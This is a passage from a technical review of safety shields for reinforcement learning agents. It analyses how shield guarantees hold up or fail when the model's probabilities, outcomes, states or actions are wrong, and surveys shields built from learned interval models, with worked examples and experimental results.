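| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

In the first model, a player has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it, and each attempt carries a penalty. An agent trained only to minimize this penalty never hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. With the shield, the agent made about 35 attempts in two minutes, and the ball never came to rest in another 10,000 runs.

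The grid has to be fine enough, because with larger cells the shield for the ball blocks more actions and may block all of them. The user also has to choose the edges of the grid and decide whether leaving it counts as safe. If leaving counts as unsafe, the shield blocks hitting a ball that is already moving fast, because the ball might then leave the grid.

Uppaal Coshy's shields come without a proof of safety, because the simulations may miss a rare outcome that leads to an unsafe cell. More sample points and repeated simulations reduce this risk but do not remove it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore test the finished shields statistically. They observed no unsafe run in 10,000 for any of the four models, which puts the probability of an unsafe run below about 0.053% with 99% confidence. (The caption of their results table states 99.47% safety, which appears to be a misprint for 99.947%.)

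## What a shield guarantees when the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee is a theorem about a model. It holds in the real environment only if the model covers everything that can happen there and how likely it is. The shield must also look up the right state, and the actions it allows in that state must be available. The table lists five ways the cart game could be wrong and whether the guarantee still holds in each case.

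| Error | Cart example | Zero-risk shield | Shield that accepts some risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much freedom for the environment | pushes are random, not deliberate | holds | holds |
| Wrong probabilities, right supports | a push causes a crash with probability 0.3, not 0.1 | holds | fails, by more on longer runs |
| Missing outcome | a trip through the wide lane can end in a crash | fails | fails, by more on longer runs |
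| Misread state | the camera takes the narrow lane for the wide one | fails | fails |
| Unavailable action | the wide lane closes | holds if another allowed action remains | may fail even then |

### Too much freedom for the environment

Suppose pushes in the narrow lane occur at random on half of the trips, while the game lets the environment push at any time. The guarantee still holds because it covers every environment strategy, including random pushing. The lane's real action risk is 0.05, but the shield uses 0.1. With a limit of 0.05, it blocks a lane that it could have allowed, but no action it allows is riskier than calculated.

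Pranger and Könighofer suggest that designers deliberately replace chance with adversarial choices to obtain worst-case guarantees. If the environment also decides whether a push ends in a crash, the guarantee no longer depends on the crash probability, but the narrow lane's risk rises to 1. A milder version lets the environment choose between a push with crash probability 0 and one with 0.3. By mixing the two, the environment can produce any probability in between, and the lane's action risk is 0.3.

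Too much caution in the model can also stop a shield from blocking anything. Suppose the wide lane has a one-in-a-million crash probability per trip, and the shield looks ten trips ahead with a risk limit of 0.05. The shield allows the wide lane, which has a risk of about 0.00001, and blocks the narrow one. If the designer instead lets an adversary decide both kinds of crash, both lanes have a risk of 1. Neither meets the limit, so the shield falls back on the least risky actions and allows both lanes because they tie. The guarantee still holds, but it only bounds the risk at 1.

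### Wrong probabilities

Suppose a push causes a crash 10% of the time in the model but 30% of the time in reality. This error doesn't affect a zero-risk shield, which depends only on supports, i.e. which outcomes have nonzero probability. A threshold shield with a limit of 0.1 still allows the narrow lane, although the real risk is three times the limit. A budget shield with a safety threshold of 0.2 allows two narrow trips, because the probability that they end in a crash is 0.19 in the model. The real probability is $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$.

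How far a whole run can deviate from the model depends on the error in each step. The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{s'} |P(s') - Q(s')|,$$

which is also the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For the push it is 0.2. Suppose it is at most $\eta$ for every state and action. Now imagine running the model and the real system side by side, from the same state and with the same strategies.

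1. As long as both runs have the same history, both players make the same choices in each.
2. The two runs can share their random draws so that the next states differ with probability at most $\eta$. For example, draw a number between 0 and 1, and let the modelled cart crash if it is below 0.1 and the real one if it is below 0.3. The runs then differ only if the number lies between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. After $k$ steps, the runs are still identical with probability at least $(1-\eta)^k$.
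4. Identical runs either both fail or both survive.

Therefore

$$\big|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{real}}(\text{failure within } k) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(\text{failure within } k)\big| \le 1-(1-\eta)^k \le k\eta.$$

If the model gives a failure probability of 0.01 over 14 steps and $\eta = 0.02$, the real probability is at most $0.01 + 14 \cdot 0.02 = 0.29$. The sharper form of the bound gives 0.26. Steps without error add nothing to the bound. In the cart game, the 14 steps make up seven trips, and only the environment's moves involve chance, so the bound drops to 0.15. These figures assume that every error pushes towards failure, and real errors may partly cancel out. But a designer who wants to guarantee that errors add at most 0.05 to the failure probability over 1,000 uncertain steps needs an $\eta$ of 0.00005.

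Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound the reward that an agent loses because its shield's model is inaccurate, and their bound includes a term of the same form, the number of steps times $\eta$. They also tested shields that treated estimated probabilities as exact. These shields often failed to meet the required level of safety when the samples were small or moderate.

### Missing outcomes

Suppose each trip through the wide lane has a 0.001 probability of ending in a crash, and the model leaves this out. The zero-risk shield sends the cart down the wide lane every time, with a modelled risk of 0. The real probability of a crash within $n$ trips is $1 - 0.999^n$, which is 63% after 1,000 trips and approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

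The $k\eta$ bound still applies, because its proof does not assume equal supports. But with $\eta = 0.001$ it reaches 1 after 1,000 trips, and over unlimited time no bound that depends only on $\eta$ can be below 1. If each trip has an unmodelled chance of a crash, however small, a cart that keeps making trips forever will eventually crash with probability 1, while the model gives 0. A smaller error only delays the crash.

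*Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2000) considers two states with payoffs 0 and 1. If the play stays in the first state forever, its long-run average payoff is 0. If it moves to the second state with probability $1/n$ at each step and then stays there, the average is 1 for every $n$. Solan proves that such jumps cannot happen if the same transitions keep positive probability, so the value of the game approaches its true value as the transition probabilities approach theirs. With payoff 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere, the average payoff is the probability of failure, so the theorem covers state risks.

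Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, adds a numerical bound. If two games have the same states, actions and supports, their values differ by at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{d}{p}\right)^{2|S|} - 1,$$

where $d$ is the largest difference in any transition probability, $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability in either game, and $|S|$ is the number of states. (The paper takes $p$ from only one of the games. That is slightly too optimistic, because a change from 0.1 to 0.05 halves a probability, while the change from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles it.) The bound holds over unlimited time. It also applies to a memoryless multi-strategy, because removing the disallowed actions and treating both players as one opponent gives another game with the same supports in model and reality. The worst failure probability among compliant strategies can therefore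 rise by no more than the bound.

For the four states of the cart game, with $p = 0.1$ and $d = 0.001$, the bound is about 0.08. For the smallest of Tempest's warehouse models, with 5,184 states, a bound of 0.05 would require knowing every probability to within about five in ten million. The bound has to grow somewhat with the number of states. In one of Chatterjee's examples, a play moves at random along a line and stops at either end. On a line of 21 states, a play that starts in the middle ends on the left with probability 0.5 if each step is equally likely to go left or right, and with probability 0.60 if the probability of going left is 0.51.

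A limit on how long the danger lasts gives another bound. Suppose a run takes at most $H$ steps on average to fail or reach a permanently safe region. The side-by-side argument then gives a difference of at most $\eta H$, because the runs have only $H$ steps on average to separate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also use $H$ and assume equal supports, since otherwise the real system might leave the region that is safe in the model. Their general-purpose estimate of $H$ grows exponentially with the number of states. For ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1, it is about $10^{11}$ steps. A useful value of $H$ has to come from knowledge of the task, such as the length of a shift.

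If the supports were equal, the model would include the crash in the wide lane, and the modeled risk over unlimited time would be 1, as it is in reality. This alone would not make the cart any safer, but the designer would see the danger and could choose a finite horizon or add a way for the cart to stop.

Chatterjee argues that designers often know the supports, because they know which variables an action can change and only have to estimate how often it changes them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also takes the possible transitions as given and learns their probabilities. This assumption seems reasonable for a slipping wheel, but less convincing for rare faults that nobody has thought of, which experience may not reveal. If the cart has a 0.001 probability of crashing on each trip, it has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without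 a crash.

### Misread states

So far the shield has always looked up the right state. Suppose a camera identifies the lanes and mistakes the narrow lane for the wide one on 5% of trips. If the environment always pushes, each trip ends in a crash with probability $0.05 \cdot 0.1 = 0.005$, and the probability of at least one crash in 100 trips is 39%, even though the shield's model is correct and its modelled risk is 0.

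Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield for this situation. They assume that the transition probabilities are known, while the camera's error rates have to be estimated from images labelled with the true state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP whose state is hidden from the agent, which receives only observations that depend on the state. From these it can calculate a belief, a probability for each possible state. In an interval POMDP, the probabilities of the observations are known only up to lower and upper bounds. The shield works as follows:

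1. Start with an ordinary shield for known states. It allows an action if the next state stays in a chosen safe set with probability at least $\gamma$.
2. For each state and each camera output, calculate a confidence interval for how often that state produces that output. All the intervals are correct together with probability at least $\lambda$.
3. During the run, keep a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. Update them after every observation so that they include every belief consistent with the intervals.
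4. Allow an action only if, under all these beliefs, the ordinary shield would allow it with probability at least $\beta$.

In the paper's worked example, the probability of the first of two states lies between 0.4 and 0.6. An observation then arrives, with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. The new probability of the first state is lowest if its old probability was 0.4 and the observation had probability 0.7 in the first state and 0.4 in the second. The two states then have weights 0.28 and 0.24, so the first has probability $0.28/0.52 \approx 0.54$. The highest value is 0.87. If an action is safe only in the first state, the shield allows it for $\beta = 0.5$ but not for $\beta = 0.6$.

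At each step, the chosen action suits the true state with probability at least $\beta$, and the system then stays in the safe set with probability at least $\gamma$. A run that starts in the safe set therefore stays there for $H$ steps with probability at least

$$(\beta\gamma)^H,$$

provided that the intervals are correct and the shield always leaves at least one action. As with other rules that judge each action separately, the bound weakens quickly. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.95$, it is 36% after 20 steps. To guarantee 95%, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.997.

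Scarbro and Mangal compared several shields in simulation. In one task an aircraft taxis along the centre line of a runway, and in another a robot avoids obstacles on a 49-cell grid while receiving only three different observations. A run counts as stuck if the shield blocks every action. The table compares the interval shield with a simpler one that treats the estimated error rates as exact, each at the setting that gave it the fewest failures in 200 runs.

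| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | exact rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Aircraft | intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacles | exact rates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacles | intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |

On the aircraft task, the intervals reduced failures and let slightly more runs finish. On the obstacle grid, they reduced failures mainly by stopping the robot. A conformal shield, which works with a set of states likely to contain the true one, relied on stopping even more. In a separate comparison on the aircraft task, it failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. All of the failure rates on the aircraft task are too high for a real runway.

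The aircraft's 25.5% failure rate is for $\beta = 0.9$, where the formula guarantees only that at least 12% of runs stay safe. The interval shield was also too slow for the other two tasks, which had 82 and 344 states. It was hardly needed in the first, balancing a pole on a cart, because the observations almost identified the state and simpler shields kept 97–99% of runs safe.

This guarantee depends on the camera's true error rates lying within the intervals. The intervals stay valid if the agent changes its behaviour and visits some states more often, because each error rate refers to a single true state. Fog or a scratched lens, however, can change the rates. The experiments included an adversary that chose the worst error rates within the intervals, but they did not test rates outside them.

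### Unavailable actions

Dräger and colleagues proposed multi-strategies partly for cases where an action becomes unavailable at run time. If every affected state still has another allowed action, the remaining allowed actions form a new multi-strategy. Every strategy that follows it also follows the original, so the guarantee still holds without recalculation. This is true even if the action disappears in the middle of a run, because for these requirements a strategy that changes over time can do no worse than the worst memoryless one.

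Their robot has to reach its goal in at most 5 moves on average. From its starting point, it may go south or east. If the way south closes, it can go east and still meet the limit. In the southwest, however, the multi-strategy allows only east. If that way closes, the robot could go back north and try the other route, but that route alone takes 5 moves on average, so the detour would exceed the limit.

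A threshold shield gives less protection. Suppose its limit is 0.1, so it allows both lanes at the depot, and then the wide lane closes for good. The shield's table still lists the narrow lane's risk as 0.1, but that figure assumes the cart takes the wide lane from then on. If the cart has to keep making deliveries through the narrow lane, the real risk is 1. The shield therefore has to recompute its table, even though an allowed action remains. The zero-risk set doesn't need recomputing as long as it keeps at least one action in each state, because its guarantee holds for any choice among the allowed actions. At the depot, however, it contains only the wide lane, so the closure leaves no allowed action there.

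A designer who expects lane closures can include them in the game as moves of the environment. Solving the game then shows in advance whether the cart can handle them. In the original game it cannot, because closing the wide lane leaves only the narrow one. Adding a third action, waiting at the depot, brings the risk back to 0.

### Conditions for a compatible environment

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* builds such assumptions into its safety theorem. Its shields come from a model written by an expert and a proof that a computer checks, instead of a solved game. The theorem applies to any compatible environment. To show that an environment is compatible, the designer must supply a map from real states to model states and a correspondence between real and modelled actions. Two conditions must then hold:

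- Whenever the model's assumptions hold and the shield allows an action, every next state that the real environment can produce is one that the model permits.
- Measurements depend on the unknown quantities, and on random noise, in the way the model specifies.

Under the first condition, the model may include outcomes that cannot really occur, as long as it includes all those that can. The state map must be correct, with no misread states, and the correspondence between actions must give every action in the model a real counterpart. If the conditions hold and the run starts in a suitable state, it stays safe forever with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This bound does not weaken with time, because the model sets limits on what can happen and contains no transition probabilities that could be slightly wrong.

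The number $\varepsilon$ pays for mistakes in learning. Take a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a train that has to stop before a given point. Its brakes slow it by 1 m/s², but an unknown constant force reduces this by up to 0.5. At 20 m/s, the shield must reserve a braking distance of

$$\frac{20^2}{2\,(1-0.5)} = 400 \text{ m}.$$

If measurements show that the force takes away at most 0.2, 250 m is enough and the train may accelerate for longer. Measurements are noisy, so each improved limit has a small probability of being wrong. The shield subtracts this probability from a total safety budget of $\varepsilon$. Once the budget runs out, the shield stops learning and keeps its latest limits.

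The agent may choose which measurements to combine, but it must choose without seeing their values and cannot reuse a measurement in a later decision. Otherwise it could take many measurements and keep only the most favourable one.

The paper compares these adaptive shields with fixed ones, which keep their most cautious limits throughout. The table shows average rewards after training.

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes without shield |
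|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varying tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft meeting an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

No shielded agent crashed. In the last task, the fixed shield always assumes that the other aircraft is an adversary. The adaptive shield drops this assumption once there is evidence that the other aircraft is following the collision-avoidance rules, so the agent can avoid drastic manoeuvres that excessive caution would cause. All these environments satisfied the compatibility conditions, so the absence of crashes is no evidence that real trains or aircraft would satisfy them.

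### Noticing a violation in time

The monitor in these shields checks the agent's actions against the model. A second monitor could check the environment by comparing each observed step with what the model permits, though its warning may come too late, depending on the error in the model.

If an unmodelled crash happens without warning, the monitor detects the model's error only when the crash occurs. It can help only if a harmless event that the model also excludes comes first. For example, if the cart always skids before it crashes, and the model contains no skids, the first skid is a reason to stop. Stopping must also be safe, which is an assumption about an environment that has just behaved differently from the model.

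If only the model's probabilities are wrong, the cart never takes a step that the model rules out, so the monitor has to count how often events occur. Suppose near misses should occur on 10% of narrow trips but occur on 30%. A monitor that raises an alarm at five near misses in 20 trips catches the error 76% of the time, and gives a false alarm 4% of the time if the model is right. The cart has to make those 20 trips first, and a fault with a probability of 0.001 per trip would usually take hundreds of trips to appear once.

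Misread states are hard to detect because the monitor relies on the same camera. It may detect an impossible sequence, such as the cart appearing to jump from one lane to the other, but if the camera consistently misidentifies the narrow lane as the wide one, the record will look plausible. A closed lane is much easier to detect, but the cart must be informed of the closure while it still has another safe action. For the original cart, which has no option to wait, that means before it leaves the depot.

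## Shields built from learned models with error bounds

A designer can measure the probabilities beforehand and build the measurement error into the model, rather than wait for a monitor to detect a wrong probability. The resulting shield is safe for every set of probabilities within the error bounds. It can fail in the real environment only if the true probabilities fall outside those bounds, and the designer chooses how unlikely that should be.

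### From samples to worst-case risks

The method has five steps:

1. Try each action in each state many times, and count how often each next state follows.
2. Turn each count into a confidence interval for the transition probability.
3. Let an adversary choose the true probabilities from within the intervals.
4. Solve the resulting game for the worst-case risk of each state and action.
5. Build a shield from these risks.

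A robust MDP is an MDP with a set of possible distributions for each action. An interval MDP is a robust MDP in which lower and upper bounds on the probabilities define these sets.

For step 2, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals. Suppose an outcome occurred in $k$ of $N$ independent trials, and the interval may miss the outcome's true probability with probability at most $\tau$. The upper end is the outcome probability at which $k$ or fewer occurrences would have a chance of $\tau/2$, and the lower end is the one at which $k$ or more would have a chance of $\tau/2$. If 100 of 1,000 pushes ended in a crash, the 95% interval ($\tau = 0.05$) runs from 8.2% to 12.0%.

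If none of them did, the lower end is 0 and the upper end $u$ satisfies $(1-u)^N = \tau/2$, so

$$u = 1 - (\tau/2)^{1/N}.$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.05$, this gives 0.37%.

A model has many transitions, and one wrong interval can be enough to make a shield unsafe. To be 95% confident that 1,000 intervals are all correct, the designer can allow each an error probability of only $\tau = 0.05/1{,}000$. The upper end of the interval after 1,000 trials without a crash then rises to about 1.05%. It grows only with the logarithm of $1/\tau$, so raising the confidence for the whole model to 99.99% would increase it to only 1.67%.

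Steps 3 and 4 change the Bellman equations in one place. With $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for the distributions that fit the intervals, the worst-case action risk is

$$\hat r(s,a) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, \hat r(s').$$

The adversary finds this maximum by giving every next state its lower bound and then handing out the remaining probability, riskiest state first, up to each upper bound. Here is an example for one action:

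| Next state | Risk | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| crash | 1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 |
| icy bridge | 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.25 |
| depot | 0 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.75. In the worst case, 0.10 of the remaining 0.25 goes to the crash and 0.15 to the bridge, so the risk is $0.15 + 0.25 \cdot 0.1 = 0.175$.

### Outcomes that never appeared in the data

Because $u$ is positive for every $N$, no amount of data proves that an outcome is impossible. After 1,000 trips through the wide lane without a crash, the model still includes a crash probability of 0.37% per trip. The worst-case risk is 3.6% over ten trips, which may be acceptable, but it is 100% over unlimited time, however much data the designer collects.

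Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues make the same point in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), using a coin that has only come up tails. The probability of eventually tossing heads is one if heads is possible at all and zero otherwise, and we cannot tell which from any finite number of tosses. Guarantees over unlimited time therefore need some knowledge that does not come from the samples.

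One option is to know the supports in advance, and another is to assume a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for every transition that exists. Under that assumption, the chance of missing a transition in $n$ trials is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. Bringing this bound below 5% takes 299 trials if $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and about three million if $p_{\min}$ is one in a million.

The assumption can be false without any sign of it in the data. If the true crash probability in the wide lane is one in a million but the designer assumes $p_{\min} = 0.01$, then 299 trips will almost certainly pass without a crash, and the model will wrongly omit crashes.

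Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a different test, which can need far more data. They conclude that no transition is missing once the lower bounds on the observed transitions' probabilities sum to more than $1 - p_{\min}$. For an action with two equally likely outcomes and $p_{\min} = 0.01$, both lower bounds must exceed about 0.495, which takes nearly 40,000 samples at 95% confidence per interval.

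### Violation budgets for uncertain probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine the intervals with violation budgets. The agent still proposes a choice $d$ and a budget $b'(s')$ for each possible next state, but its current budget $b$ must now cover the average under the worst probabilities in the intervals:

$$\sum_a d(a) \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, b'(s') \le b.$$

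The worst-case risk $\hat r(s')$ replaces $r(s')$ as the lowest budget that the agent may declare.

If the cart has a safety threshold of 0.2 and the environment always pushes, a shield that uses the exact crash probability of 0.1 allows two narrow trips. If the designer has only the data from the 1,000 pushes with 100 crashes, the shield must use the upper end of the interval, 0.12. One narrow trip then leaves a budget of $(0.2 - 0.12)/0.88 \approx 0.09$, too little for a second. To allow the second trip, the upper end would have to fall below 0.106, which takes about 12,000 pushes if a tenth of them end in a crash.

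The soundness theorem covers the real MDP. If all the intervals are correct, every strategy the shield accepts keeps the failure probability of a run within the threshold, during and after training. In the experiments, the intervals were all correct with 95% confidence. The researchers sample in a simulator because there is no shield yet at that stage.

An unlucky sample affects every later run of the same shield, so the confidence level matters separately from the safety threshold. Before any data is collected, a threshold of 1% and a confidence of 95% guarantee only that a given run fails with probability at most $0.95 \cdot 0.01 + 0.05 \cdot 1 \approx 6\%$. Raising the confidence level takes little extra data, so a designer with a strict threshold should probably ask for much more than 95%.

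A second theorem limits how much reward this caution costs. Here $\eta$ is the largest total variation distance between the true probabilities and any others in the intervals, and $H$ is the bound on the expected length of a run from the previous section. The best safe strategy for the real MDP may exceed the threshold by up to $\eta H$ in the worst case. Suppose some other strategy stays below the threshold by a margin $\kappa$ even then. Mixing the two meets the threshold if the second has weight

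$$w = \frac{\eta H}{\kappa + \eta H}.$$

If the total reward always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the mixture loses at most $2Bw$. The theorem adds a term for any inaccuracy in the computed risks, and requires that the intervals determine the supports exactly. As the amount of data grows, $\eta$ and the loss shrink towards 0. With $\kappa = 0.05$ and $H = 50$, however, the bound guarantees a loss below a tenth of $B$ only if $\eta$ is below about 0.00005.

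The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and PAC-MAN, with up to 20,000 samples per action in each state. Unlike the shields built on point estimates, the interval shields met the required safety level throughout. In one version of PAC-MAN, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. With more data, the reward under the interval shields approached the reward under a shield built from the exact model.

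The samples are small, with 15 episodes per evaluation and curves averaged over three training runs. By the formula above, even 45 episodes without a failure would give a 95% interval for the failure probability that reaches 7.9%. The case for the interval shields therefore rests on the theorem. The experiments are better evidence against the point estimates, since frequent failures show up even in small tests.

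### Given intervals, recorded data and live training

Three other methods also use intervals. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, compute multi-strategies for user-supplied intervals. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from a fixed set of recorded data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a shield built from data collected while the agent trains.

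| Method | Limit applies to | Safe while the agent learns? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust budget shield | whole run | yes, after the sampling | 95% in the experiments |
| Robust multi-strategy | whole run | yes, if the learner keeps to it | that of the supplied intervals |
| Offline shield | each action | the agent takes no actions while learning | 90% in the experiments |
| Adaptive shield | each action | no guarantee | none by default |

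Huynh and colleagues compute robust multi-strategies by adapting the integer program of Dräger and colleagues to interval probabilities. Their program maximises the number of allowed actions while ensuring that every compliant strategy meets the requirement for all probabilities in the intervals.

In one example, a robot has to reach a goal with probability at least 0.65. A fast action succeeds with probability 0.78, give or take an error $\varepsilon$. A medium action is safer, but the robot has to use it twice, so its error counts twice. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the multi-strategy allows only the fast action at the start. It allows both actions if $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.05 or the required probability falls to 0.6.

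The program can handle the adversary in two ways. It can add a constraint for every extreme point of the interval set, but the number of these points can grow exponentially with the number of next states. Alternatively, it can use linear-programming duality. The adversary's best choice gives the minimum of a small linear program, which equals the maximum of its dual program. The main program can then include the dual program's variables instead of listing extreme points.

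| Model (largest version) | States | Actions kept by a single strategy | Actions kept by the multi-strategy | Time, extreme points | Time, duality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 640 | 26% | 99% | 145 s | 4 s |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 567 | 33% | 97% | 2,565 s | 4,030 s |
| Robot among obstacles | 113,036 | 24% | 74% | 3 s | 15 s |
| Warehouse robot | 11,012 | 50% | 99.98% | 0.7 s | 3 s |

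For the aircraft model, where actions have many possible next states, duality reduced the program from 2.8 million constraints to about 60,000. On the other models it only added variables. As with static penalties, the score also includes actions in states that the multi-strategy never reaches, so the percentages may overstate the remaining freedom.

**Offline shields.** Galesloot and colleagues consider an agent that cannot experiment. Before deployment, it must improve on an older strategy, the baseline, using only recordings of that strategy. The algorithms they shield are cautious about reward. One of them departs from the baseline only for actions that occur often enough in the data, but this gives no protection if the baseline itself is dangerous.

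Their shield allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still reach a target before any unsafe state with probability above $1-\theta$. Like other threshold shields, it does not account for risks taken earlier in the run. It also requires knowing which transitions have nonzero probability. The researchers apply the shield to both the baseline and the new strategy.

For the intervals they use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of

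$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}$$

on either side of the observed frequency. This is simple but wasteful for rare events. After 1,000 trials without a crash, the 95% bound is 4.3%, compared with 0.37% from Clopper-Pearson. The researchers also centre the intervals on estimates that they have smoothed towards equal probabilities. Strictly speaking, the inequality does not cover this, although the wide margins probably make up for it.

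Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times on four benchmarks. With small datasets, the shielded algorithms did better than the unshielded ones, especially in the worst 1% of repetitions. In a PAC-MAN maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of repetitions with a shield scored higher than the average without one, whatever the size of the dataset. On a slippery 8 × 8 grid with holes, shielded strategies learned from little data stayed out of the holes but did not reach the goal.

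With so little data, the formal guarantee may have contributed little. If each action on that grid has three possible outcomes, 50 samples of an action give a margin of about 0.31. Where no action meets the limit, the shield allows those closest to it, and the theorem does not cover such states. In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline got worse as the data grew. The wider intervals from smaller datasets had provided part of the earlier protection by blocking more actions. As the intervals narrowed and $\theta$ stayed the same, more actions passed.

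The adaptive shielding method starts with known supports (which transitions are possible) but no data on their probabilities. After every 1,000 training episodes, it re-estimates the probabilities and recomputes the shield with a 100-step horizon and a risk limit of 0.05. A cautious shield can block untried actions along with dangerous ones, which prevents the agent from collecting the data needed to tell them apart. The agent therefore picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of its steps. A 100-step episode has an over 99% chance of including at least one such random step.

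The researchers compare point estimates, Hoeffding intervals and a default method for estimating the model. The default starts from a wide interval and gives it the weight of a few samples, at most ten in the experiments. Its intervals narrow quickly, which makes the shield useful early on, but they have no stated confidence level. Suppose the starting interval covers almost everything from 0 to 1 and has the weight of ten samples, and 100 of 1,000 pushes cause a crash. The new interval runs from 9.9% to 10.9%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 8.2% to 12.0%. If the true probability is 10%, an interval as narrow as the default's contains it only about 40% of the time.

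The shields still prevented many accidents. The researchers trained 100 agents for each setting and calculated how often the final strategies failed. Near a simulated gravity well, 3.9% of episodes were unsafe with the default shield and 99.2% without a shield. In a task where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping at every step, the rates were 0% with the shield and 40.1% without it. Both roads take 100 steps. Shields that looked at most 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous one, and the rate was again 40.1%.

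For an aircraft avoiding another, the rate was 8.3%, above the limit of 5% for a single action. The shield mostly fell back on the least risky actions. It favoured routes the agent had tried often, whose intervals were narrower, over safer ones it had hardly tried. Updating the shield every 250 episodes raised the rate to 12.9%. Near the gravity well, the same change lowered the rate to 0%, but the agent earned much less reward.

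Even without the random steps, Hoeffding intervals alone would not give the adaptive method a guarantee for the whole of training. A confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but this method recomputes its intervals as the data grow, nine times over 10,000 episodes. If each set of intervals is correct with probability 90%, the union bound guarantees only a 10% chance that all nine sets are correct.

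Kueffner and colleagues found this error in the correctness proofs of most earlier methods that alternate between sampling and solving. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) is an exception because it gives the first calculation half of the permitted error, the second a quarter, and so on. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that are correct at all sample sizes at once with the stated probability. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. An adaptive shield could use such sequences, but random steps that ignore the shield would also have to stop.

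Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) developed a forerunner of the adaptive method that uses no probabilities. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, they learn an automaton from the agent's past runs by merging situations that led to similar outcomes, and regularly compute a new shield from it. The shield can block an action the agent has never tried if a similar one went wrong before. Unlike a robust shield, it allows actions about which it has no evidence, so it guarantees safety only in the limit, once the data cover everything the agent can do. It reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77% in a car-racing task, and from 6,996 to 5,623 in a grid world with a second robot.

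### Learning when there is an opponent

Suppose the cart makes 1,000 trips through the narrow lane and nobody pushes it. If pushes occur at random with a fixed probability, the 95% interval for that probability has an upper end of 0.37%. But if an opponent decides when to push, the count gives no bound. The opponent may be waiting for a valuable load, or may respond to a change in the cart's strategy, and could push on every trip from now on.

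The model therefore has to keep the push as an available choice, and the data can only narrow the probabilities of its outcomes. This requires a complete list of the opponent's actions, and past behaviour cannot confirm that the list is complete. It also requires samples of each action. If nobody has ever pushed the cart, the interval for the probability of a crash after a push still runs from 0 to 1, so the narrow lane has a worst-case risk of 1.

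Ashok and colleagues gave the first method that learns the value of a stochastic game with a stated confidence. They note that an opponent could hide its best strategy until sampling is over, so they assume that either the learner can choose the opponent's actions during sampling or the opponent plays fairly. This assumption is harmless in a simulator, where the designer can play both sides, but much less plausible for data recorded in the presence of a real adversary.

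The method alternates between simulating runs and computing lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a target. It uses only a lower bound on each observed transition's probability and assigns the remaining probability to the worst case for the lower bound on reaching the target, and to the best case for the upper bound. Suppose an action leads either to the target or to a dead end, and four of five samples reached the dead end. With a permitted error of 0.1, the dead end has a probability of at least 0.32, so the upper bound on reaching the target falls from 1 to 0.68.

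The researchers ran the method for 30 minutes on models that included the power grid and the sensor network from Dräger and colleagues' tests. They gave the learner the number of next states for each action in one setting, and only a minimum probability in the other. The table gives the width of the final interval for each game.

| Game | States | Number of next states known | Only $p_{\min}$ known |
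|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 1,240 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Cloud services | 8,842 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| Team formation | 12,476 | 0 | 1 |
| Power grid, first requirement | 62,245 | 0.096 | 1 |
| Power grid, second requirement | 62,245 | 0.0006 | 1 |

A width of 1 means the method learned nothing, so knowing the structure of the game mattered far more than the number of states. The widths of 0 probably occur where the structure alone determines the answer.

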